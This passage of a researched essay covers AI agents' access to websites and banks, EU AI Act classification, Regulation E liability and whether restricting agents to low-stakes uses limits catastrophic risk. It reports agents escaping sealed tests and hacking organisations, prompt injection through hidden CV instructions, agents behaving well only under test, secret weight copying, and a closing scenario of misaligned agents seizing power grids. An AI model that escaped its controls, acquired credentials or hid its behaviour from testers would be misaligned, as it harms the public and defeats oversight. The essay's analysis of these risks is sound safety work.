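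Limits set by the service hold however the model behaves, just as the limits of a hotel company's search-only tool do. That is an advantage for anyone worried about misaligned AI, but the service can also use its power to set limits for its own benefit.

### Security, liability and deposits

Companies that block agents mostly cite security. A customer who shares a password trusts the agent's maker to store it safely and the agent to use it properly. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money were insecure. The bank's executives also said customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they didn't want. United, by contrast, promised to tell customers where to get help after an agent's mistake.

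The security argument sometimes confuses the danger from criminals' agents with the danger from customers' agents. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. A rule against customers' shopping assistants would not have kept those agents out, although better detection of automated logins might help against both dangers.

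Companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents away. Agents bypass the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages, and Amazon has raised this as an objection to Muse. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon is suing, argued in court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Schwab has its own assistant, Charley, and its shares fell more than 6% in one session on fears about Muse.

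Agents could cause banks to lose the cheap deposits they use to make loans. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, warned in September that agents might constantly compare interest rates and move their users' savings to wherever they earn most. American current accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms paid between 3.3% and 5%. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn $400 a year instead of $10.

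Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, called this fear exaggerated, since customers can already find better rates and switch online in a few minutes. But many people don't get around to it, so an agent that did it for them could make a difference.

These motives are hard for an outsider to separate. View-only access lets an agent tell a customer about a better rate but leaves the customer to move the money. That protects the customer from the agent's mistakes and also protects the bank's deposits. A better test of a bank's motives would be whether it allows transfers once it has a safe way to check them. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to support agents.

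### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The leading American court case predates all of the autumn's blocks. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional built-in agent called the Assistant. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the store, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity kept sending them. Amazon argued that trespass was no more lawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and a danger to user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

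Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon could cite a 2016 case about Facebook, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their logins (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

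In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of its store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect and vacated it on 4 August.

The appeals court decided that the user accessed Amazon, with Comet's Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. The browser on the user's own computer then requests the pages from Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an agent.

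The court stressed that its decision was narrow: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that the result might be different if an agent contacted a website directly instead of working through the user's device.

That could matter a lot for newer products such as Muse, which runs on a virtual machine, and dots, which have their own computers. Neither has to work through a browser on the user's laptop. An agent in the cloud can have the same login and do the same harm as one in Comet, yet the CFAA might treat their makers differently. Although the browser's location is a sensible way to decide who accessed a computer, it is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is.

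Each company also has its own analogy for an agent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Safari's autofill doesn't choose what to buy, whereas a delivery app is a separate business between the restaurant and the diner. A shopping agent partly resembles both, and it becomes less like autofill as it makes more of the decisions. The judges did not choose between the analogies.

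Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions, but the court refused on 10 September.

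On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can show that Comet communicates with its store differently from how the judges understood it, the August ruling may not help Perplexity much.

A contract claim is a serious threat on its own. The Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn, won an important CFAA ruling but was later found to have broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

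Contract law could also shift attention to the customer, who agreed to Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's analysis, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. In his view, if websites can enforce any restriction they write, people may break rules they have never read, but otherwise a website that has clearly refused agents has little legal support.

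For now, no single party in the United States decides which actions an agent can take on a website. Users can bring an agent like Comet to a site without the agent's maker necessarily breaking the federal hacking law, but the site can still ban the agent in its terms or try to block it with software.

### When an agent looks like a person

A website has to recognise an agent before it can block it. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

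If an agent isn't honestly labelled, a company has to look for indirect signs, such as unusually fast or regular clicks. Because most visitors are people, even an accurate detector can block more people than agents. Suppose a bank has a million logins a week, of which 100 are by agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agent logins and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the human ones. If the bank blocks every login the detector flags, it will block 90 by agents and about 1,000 by people, so more than nine in ten blocked logins will be human.

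The bank could ask everyone it flags for a one-time code instead of blocking them. That would be less of a nuisance, but a password manager may be able to supply the code for the agent. If the website becomes too difficult to use, an agent may also try another route, such as the call centres in Axios's report.

Blocking still does some good. It stops agents that identify themselves, raises the cost of building ones that don't, and discourages large companies from advertising a service that half the banks refuse. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, quotes Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity company Trua, as saying that blocking "just delays the inevitable". Ananthanpillai prefers verified identity tokens, which companies like Trua have an interest in promoting. But a delay may be useful if banks use the time to build safer ways for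 agents to gain access.

### What identification would change

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing a standard called Poppy for agents that act on a person's behalf. It covers how an agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and carries out a task, from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage.

If services could reliably recognise agents, they would no longer have to choose between full access and none. United could let an agent change a seat but require the traveller to answer the question about explosives. A bank could let an agent pay a regular electricity bill but ask the customer before it paid anyone new. The bank could also tell from its records whether the customer or the agent had made a disputed transfer. Banks could then count agents' mistakes much more accurately, which would help settle whether Axios's cases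 were rare.

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. If shops turn away every agent they recognise, customers will prefer a disguised shopping agent to an equally careful one that identifies itself, because only the disguised one will work. Agent makers therefore have little reason to adopt a standard for identifying their agents unless services promise some access in return, and services may not want to promise that to a competitor.

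A plain-text label wouldn't be enough, because any program can copy it. A digital signature would be much harder to fake, although an agent could still omit it. A signature also shows only whose agent it is. If a malicious web page tricked Muse into sending someone's savings to a stranger, Muse's signature would still be valid. The bank would have to catch the transfer some other way, such as by checking it against limits the customer had signed in advance.

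## Do laws that sort AI by its intended use still catch agents?

Lawmakers usually have to decide in advance which AI systems need strict rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this largely by intended use. It places heavy duties on companies that make software for screening job applicants and few on those that make assistants for booking hotels. This works well for a product with a single job, but an agent can do both jobs with the same tools and logins.

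Other rules depend less on intended use. The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of the models behind agents, and Regulation E, an American rule on electronic bank transfers, applies to individual transactions.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can become high-risk in either of two ways, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out. It can be part of a product that needs outside safety checks, such as a lift or a medical device, or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services.

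The intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has in mind. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, regulators determine it from the company's instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. Secure Privacy, which writes about compliance, adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a company if its marketing invites them.

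Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and show that the systems comply before selling them. Providers of other systems have much lighter duties, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

A system with a purpose on the Annex III list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk and only does one of the following:

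- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improving work that a person has already finished
- spotting patterns in past decisions, without replacing a person's judgement
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating files

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

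Adding a human approver does not exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how it interprets Article 6. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under these guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. This approach seems wise, given how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

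### An errands agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent for errands such as booking travel and tidying an inbox. A restaurant owner has 200 applications for a waiter's job in their inbox and asks the agent for help with them.

| Request | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Put the applications in a folder | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Translate the CVs | Exempt, as preparation |
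| Summarise each applicant's strengths | Unclear, because a summary may steer the decision and may count as profiling |
| Rank the applicants and reject the lowest 150 | High-risk |

All four tasks require only access to the inbox. With one more sentence, the owner can move the agent from an exempt task to a high-risk one without anyone installing new software or granting a new permission. The company's description of its product was accurate when the owner bought it.

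The opposite mismatch, a mundane task given to an agent with broad access, is more troubling for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. The signed-in assistant that books a hotel in Lisbon can also read its user's email and reset the passwords of other accounts, but hotel booking is not on the Act's high-risk list. The Act's test thus gives legal force to a low-stakes label based on the agent's task rather than on the actions it can take. The test does catch a system with a serious purpose and few tools, such as one that can only score exams.

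### Who becomes responsible

If the agent's maker advertises it for recruitment, the maker has to meet the duties of a high-risk system's provider. If the maker sells it only for errands, Article 25 can shift those duties to the restaurant owner, because a business that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Secure Privacy notes that this includes repurposing a general-purpose system.

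The owner would then have to document and test a system built on a model that nobody at the restaurant can inspect. Article 25 requires the original maker to provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. Such a prohibition therefore protects the maker and leaves the owner with the least help.

It is unclear how far Article 25 applies in everyday use. A start-up that builds a recruitment service on the agent has clearly changed the agent's purpose. A restaurant owner who types a single request may also have changed it, or may only have misused the product. A family that uses the agent to choose a babysitter might not be covered at all, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

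If the maker describes its agent vaguely, for example as one that "handles your office work", hiring could be part of the intended purpose, and the maker might remain responsible. The agent could also propose the task itself, as dots and Muse sometimes do. If it offers to rank the applicants and the owner agrees, the maker's design and the owner's consent have both contributed to the new use. Article 25 was written for companies and people who change a system's purpose, and doesn't specify what happens when the system suggests the change.

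The Commission's draft guidelines close at least one loophole. A company can't avoid high-risk status by dividing a hiring decision among several agents, because the draft treats those agents and the one coordinating them as a single system. The draft, published on 19 May 2026, is not binding, but the law firm PLMJ expects supervisors to take the guidelines into account. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

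The high-risk duties have not begun. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until the Annex III rules apply, an applicant whom the restaurant's agent rejects unfairly has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

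### Rules that follow the model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. Every developer must publish a summary of its training data, for example, and most must document their models, though many open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

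These duties suit agents better in one respect. If a model tends to mistake real targets for simulated ones, its developer has to deal with that whether customers use it for hotels or for hiring. But the developer doesn't know which logins the restaurant owner will give the agent, so it can estimate how often the model follows a stranger's instructions but not how much money a stranger could take from that restaurant.

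The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It already has a difficult case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office asked, among other things, whether companies test their models in environments the models can't escape.

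Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. So far the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Does the Act cover research testing?

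The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The agents broke into other organisations during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans take the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The wording of the Act gives some support to both sides. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use, which would be odd if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although neither company meant to test its agents on real organisations.

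The Act may apply to some models and not others. The exemption for unreleased models is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when it took part in OpenAI's incident. But the unreleased research model did far more, so if the Act covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would leave out most of what happened.

A broad exemption would also leave a dangerous gap, because companies often test their models without the safeguards that customers get. But regulators want companies to look for dangerous abilities before release. Fining them for every accident could make them test or disclose less, and the Commission learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. It would make more sense to penalise companies for isolating their tests carelessly than for testing as such.

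The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a claim concerns the harm and the company's precautions, so it doesn't depend on the European exemption, but a court can hear it only after the harm has happened.

### A bank transfer the customer didn't want

Regulation E is much narrower. It protects people in the United States from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their personal accounts. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. If it can't, the customer loses at most $50 if they report the problem within two days, or $500 if they report it within 60, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). After 60 days there is no limit.

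This protection has an exception for customers who share their logins. According to *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the rule and official comments published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a customer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, a means of access and permission to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds that permission. The customer regains protection for later transfers by telling the bank that the person no longer has permission.

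The exception makes sense for people, because a bank can't know what a customer told her brother. It is harder to apply to an agent. Suppose a traveller gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay a $900 deposit to a guesthouse in Lisbon, but $9,000 goes to a stranger. Her protection may depend on who, in law, made the transfer:

| Who made the transfer | Probable result | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
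| The traveller, using the agent as a tool | The transfer is not unauthorised, because the rule requires someone other than the customer to have made it | $9,000 |
| The company that runs the agent | The exception for shared logins applies | $9,000 |
| A thief who hijacked the agent with a prompt injection | The transfer may be unauthorised, because she never gave the thief her login | At most $50, if she reports it within two days |

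Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent can't be the person who made the transfer. If the agent made a mistake and no fraud was involved, the traveller seems to lose either way. She has a better argument if a thief caused the transfer, because the rule protects customers when someone obtains their login through fraud. A bank could reply that the thief never obtained the login and only influenced an agent that already had it.

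In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant as its user's tool. That ruling concerned a hacking law, and nobody has to apply it to bank transfers. But the same reasoning could protect an agent's maker from a shop's legal claims and leave the user liable for bank transfers the agent makes.

New ways to sign in complicate the exception further. When 1Password fills in a login for Claude, the model never sees the password, so it is debatable whether the customer has given the password to anyone. An access token that only lets an agent view a balance is a different case, since the agent couldn't use it to make a transfer.

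Credit cards protect customers somewhat better. The law limits their liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and an agent that overspends might have such authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The traveller would therefore be wiser to let the agent pay the guesthouse by credit card than to give it her bank login.

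### Have regulators or courts decided?

The analysis on Mondaq states flatly that once a customer has handed over credentials, the law presumes a transfer is authorised, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, treats it as an open question whether giving an AI agent access has this effect. The question does seem open, although the Mondaq analysis may well prove right. In January 2026 the association found that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on agents and payments, and no court seems to have settled the matter. Lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

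Although it is still unsettled whether laws that sort AI by intended use catch agents, Wells Fargo changed its online agreement on 24 November 2026 to cover outside AI agents. Under the new terms, the bank regards an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*).

The clause may have less legal effect than it appears to. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a bank can't rely on a contract that removes Regulation E's protection from customers who shared their account information. Wells Fargo hardly needs the clause if the exception for shared logins already covers an agent's mistake, and the clause can't remove the customer's protection if the exception doesn't cover a hijacked agent. It could still discourage customers from complaining, because most of those who read anything will read the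 agreement and not the regulation.

California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The state's findings could show how regulators interpret the exception.

Even with a clear rule, evidence would be a problem. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The traveller's request for a $900 payment is in her conversation with the agent, while the bank's records show only a correct login and a $9,000 transfer. If she had signed limits in advance, as in AP2, both sides could check the transfer against them.

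### One case under all three kinds of rule

Suppose one country has all three kinds of rule in force, including the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed. The restaurant owner asks the errands agent to shortlist applicants and refund three candidates' train fares from her personal bank account. The agent rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history. It then opens a CV with hidden instructions to send $2,000 to a stranger, and makes the payment.

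| The rule depends on | What it covers here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use (the AI Act's high-risk test) | The unfair shortlist, even if the agent had no access to money | The same agent, with the same bank login, when it does an errand that isn't on the list |
| Model (duties for general-purpose models) | The developer's work to make the model resist hidden instructions | The owner's decision to connect a bank account, and any compensation for her or the applicants |
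| Action (Regulation E) | The $2,000 transfer, if the law treats the thief as having made it | The applicants, the same loss from a business account, and possibly any transfer by an agent that has the owner's login |

The rules also differ in whether they apply before or after harm. High-risk duties and model duties can prevent harm because companies have to meet them before anything goes wrong. Regulation E applies mostly afterwards, but a bank that may have to pay for losses has a reason to prevent them. If the customer has to pay whenever an agent is involved, the bank loses much of that reason, and the agent's maker may have little reason to prevent losses either.

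The high-risk duties might have prevented the theft as well as the unfair shortlist, because they include protection against attacks. Someone checking the system properly should have asked why an agent that reads strangers' CVs could also make bank transfers. But the law would have required that check only because hiring is on the list. If the owner had asked the agent to pay suppliers' invoices instead, the high-risk duties would not have applied, even though hidden text in an invoice could have caused the same $2,000 loss.

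## Does keeping AI to low-stakes uses still limit catastrophic risk?

Keeping AI to low-stakes uses still limits catastrophic risk if people restrict what the AI can access. Giving it only minor tasks without restricting its access reduces the risk much less. Even tight restrictions may fail as models become more capable, though people disagree about how soon. Some would limit how long agents can act without human involvement, while others think it is too early to worry about catastrophe.

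### Losses and catastrophes

An emptied bank account or a deleted database can be a disaster for its owner, but the restriction argument is about something much worse. Stix and colleagues make the difference more precise. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. The cheapest would cost about $30 billion. They divide events into three groups by how much harm they do and how hard it is to stop:

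- A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain. It costs less than about $1.4 billion, a limit based on the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone. The other four scenarios, which end in human extinction, belong here.

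Stix and colleagues class both the database deletion at Replit and Operator's egg purchase as deviations. Much larger losses would be deviations too. If half a million shopping agents each wasted $100 a day, they would take 28 days to lose $1.4 billion, and the company running them could stop the losses by switching them off.

Cost is an imperfect measure, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. An event with little immediate cost can still make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if an agent secretly copied its model's weights to an outside server, the immediate cost might be close to zero, but people might never find every copy.

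### Limiting what an AI can reach

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting three things outside the model:

- the deployment context, which is the AI's job and the place where it does it
- its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access
- its permissions, which are the actions it is authorised to take with them

For example, an agent needs both access to a social media site and permission to publish before it can post there, and it may have the access without the permission.

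Stix and colleagues apply these ideas to an assistant that summarises and answers emails. They first ask whose inbox it is. An inbox full of newsletters and party invitations is a low-stakes context, while one whose contents could endanger someone's life is not, although "email assistant" describes both. They then go through the access that someone has proposed for the assistant in the low-stakes inbox:

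| Proposed access | Problem | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | The assistant doesn't need it to answer emails | No internet access |
| Deleting emails | The user may not be able to recover them | Archiving only |
| The user's files | The assistant could attach a confidential one | One folder that only the user can add to |
| The whole inbox | It could reveal one person's messages to another | The current conversation only |
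| The calendar | It could disclose a private appointment | Busy and free times only |
| Downloading attachments | It could download malicious software | No downloads, or only safer types of file |

The narrower assistant can still do most of its job, and its limits don't depend on the model behaving well. Stix and colleagues advise rechecking those limits if a more capable model replaces the old one or the user starts receiving more confidential messages.

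Companies can apply the same approach to powerful models. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that could repair problems in a company's data by itself, but the company has a supervisor approve the consequential repairs because a bad one could disrupt its operations. The company could restrict the agent further by having it only recommend repairs, which people would then carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that limiting how agents can affect the world makes them much easier to oversee.

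But Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last. Limits make an AI less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to remove them, especially if their rivals already have. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, or find a way around the limits.

"The Loss of Control Playbook" describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if it is misaligned or simply malfunctions. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these triggers. The paper concludes that society is very likely to face a loss of control eventually.

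That conclusion depends on the danger persisting. If the chance of losing control stayed at 1% a year, the chance of it happening within a century would be about 63%. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues don't estimate these chances, so their argument is a good reason to keep improving safeguards but doesn't show that the safeguards must fail.

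### When a harmless task needs dangerous skills

A more fundamental objection is that some apparently harmless tasks require an AI that is dangerous to build at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develop this objection in an online supplement, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*

They report that senior people in AI once suggested using a highly persuasive AI to convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only have to talk, so it would not need robots or a biology laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply as follows:

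1. Politicians would be wary of an AI known for changing people's minds.
2. To succeed anyway, it would have to predict in detail how people might react and steer them towards an unlikely outcome.
3. That takes general reasoning skills. Developers train an AI instead of designing each part, so they can't confine those skills to persuasion.
4. An AI with such skills could also notice that escaping its operators' control would serve its own goals.

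They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars, which nobody should expect to be unable to drive blue ones.

An AI could be limited to producing mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. People would hardly need to read its output, so it would have little chance to manipulate them. But Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theorem would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. The AI couldn't prove "I am safe to use", because that is not a mathematical statement. A worldwide ban on every other kind of AI might work, but then the ban would be protecting people rather than the proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse supporters of such plans of playing a "shell game" by treating the AI as narrow when they discuss its dangers and as almost unlimited when they discuss its benefits.

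This is a strong argument against relying on a restricted AI to save the world, but a weaker one against a hotel-booking assistant, which doesn't have to be superhuman at anything. A company could run the assistant on a small model that would be useless for hacking.

In practice, companies often use the same general models for errands and much harder work. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available when copies of it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a model used for mild tasks isn't necessarily mild itself.

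Stix and colleagues could answer that a model needs access as well as skill. A model that is excellent at hacking can do little through a hotel search tool, unless the tool has a security flaw. How well access restrictions work therefore depends on whether a model can obtain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this in a test that the company thought it had sealed off, and a more capable model should be better at it.

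Restriction probably works well for some range of models, but nobody knows where that range ends. A very persuasive model might not need to find a security flaw, because it could talk a user into giving it more access. But the supplement offers arguments and analogies, not measurements, and the last step of its argument assumes that the AI has goals its operators don't share.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

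In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes judging agents by how long they operate without a person. The EU's threshold for powerful models counts only training calculations, but Osogami points out that agents also gain ability by reasoning for longer after training. Counting the calculations behind that reasoning would be difficult, because an agent can store the results and use them later, or pass them to another agent.

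Osogami focuses instead on the number of actions an AI takes. Developers can exclude plainly dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so that each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances. A few of these in a row are probably harmless too, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions are harmless when an AI has chosen them to work together.

In the simplest version of the rule, a regulator allows an agent to take *T* actions in a row once there is good evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk. If agents had a good record with 50 actions, they could take 51 before a person had to step in. The company would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it can take alone and why shorter sequences seem safe. The company could leave out steps with no outside effect, such as the agent's private reasoning.

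This rule addresses a weakness of checking each action separately. The grocery agent in the earlier example placed 12 reasonable orders and spent nearly twice what its owner intended. If it had been required to stop after five orders, the owner would have reviewed the spending at about $325.

Showing that longer sequences are safe is much harder. With only nine kinds of action, there are 81 possible sequences of two actions and about 12 quintillion of 20, even ignoring where the agent clicks and what it types, so testers can try only a tiny sample. Osogami also warns that an agent might recognise a test, or behave well until a certain date. Such an agent could build an excellent record over short sequences and then use the extra freedom to do harm.

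A short sequence of actions can also do more harm than a long one. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds, while another agent might safely make thousands of edits to a document. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, and argues only that longer sequences make more outcomes possible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and the effort or expense of reversing it, not on who authorised it. A Bitcoin payment, for example, is irreversible even if a person approved it.

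Deployments therefore need limits on autonomy as well as access, and Osogami's proposal includes both. Under it, an agent would be unfit for release if its possible actions were too open-ended for anyone to ensure each one was safe. A strict reading of that rule might exclude many signed-in browser agents, because a click can do almost anything the website allows.

Groups of agents are also harder to limit, because 1,200 agents that can each take 50 actions can take 60,000 together. Osogami would count the group's actions together, which a central controller could do. Without a controller, the agents would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collaborated deliberately, but OpenAI had no approved channel between them where it could count their actions.

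How much a restriction to low-stakes uses limits risk also depends on what the user does when an agent stops for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. A user who approves every request without reading it is close to an observer, however often the agent stops.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests having people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the actions are, instead of approving every step. Agents that prove reliable could then earn more autonomy. This seems more practical than one limit for all actions, but even a long record of successful hotel bookings is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the chance to take over a company's servers.

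### The case that concern is premature

Most of what agents do is far from catastrophic. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, very few actions appeared irreversible, and a person seemed to be involved in most of them. The known accidents caused limited losses, and people stopped them. Fraud and data leaks already harm users. If regulators concentrate on a remote catastrophe, they may neglect those problems and needlessly make useful agents more annoying to use.

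Research on AI systems' tendencies gives this view some support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. It rates the evidence for six of them as "weakly plausible". The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances. The paper calls autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results.

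Word choice can also make the danger sound better established than it is. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticises “rogue” as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues, but it reports that recent incidents have led more researchers to call for slower AI development.

The usage figures are good evidence about ordinary risk but poor evidence about catastrophe. If agents caused a catastrophe once in every billion actions, a random sample of a million actions would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Researchers could find nothing alarming in that sample, and the risk could still be unacceptable if agents took many billions of actions a year.

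Usage can also change quickly. Anthropic found a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users could give models the rest of that autonomy without waiting for a new model. Anthropic expects risky and highly autonomous uses to become more common.

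Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the evidence, not to estimate a probability, so the phrase doesn't mean "unlikely". The evidence is weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, and better ones might be too dangerous to run. The assessment covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it doesn't cover the models that broke into real organisations in 2026. Uuk and colleagues recommend investing more in testing without taking resources away from better-established risks.

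It is reasonable to reject predictions that errand agents will soon cause a catastrophe, but less reasonable to wait for proof of danger before limiting their access. People get used to what an agent can do, so a company will find it easier to leave out an unnecessary permission now than to remove it later.

### From an errand to a catastrophe

Suppose an employee of an electricity company uses an agent to book business trips. The agent's browser is signed in to the employee's work email and some internal systems. Thousands of people at other electricity companies have similar agents built on the same model. The model has developed an aim its makers didn't intend, and more access would help it achieve that aim. The agents collect credentials, exploit security flaws and reach the systems that control the power supply. By the time people understand what is happening, they can't regain control,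 and several countries lose electricity for months.

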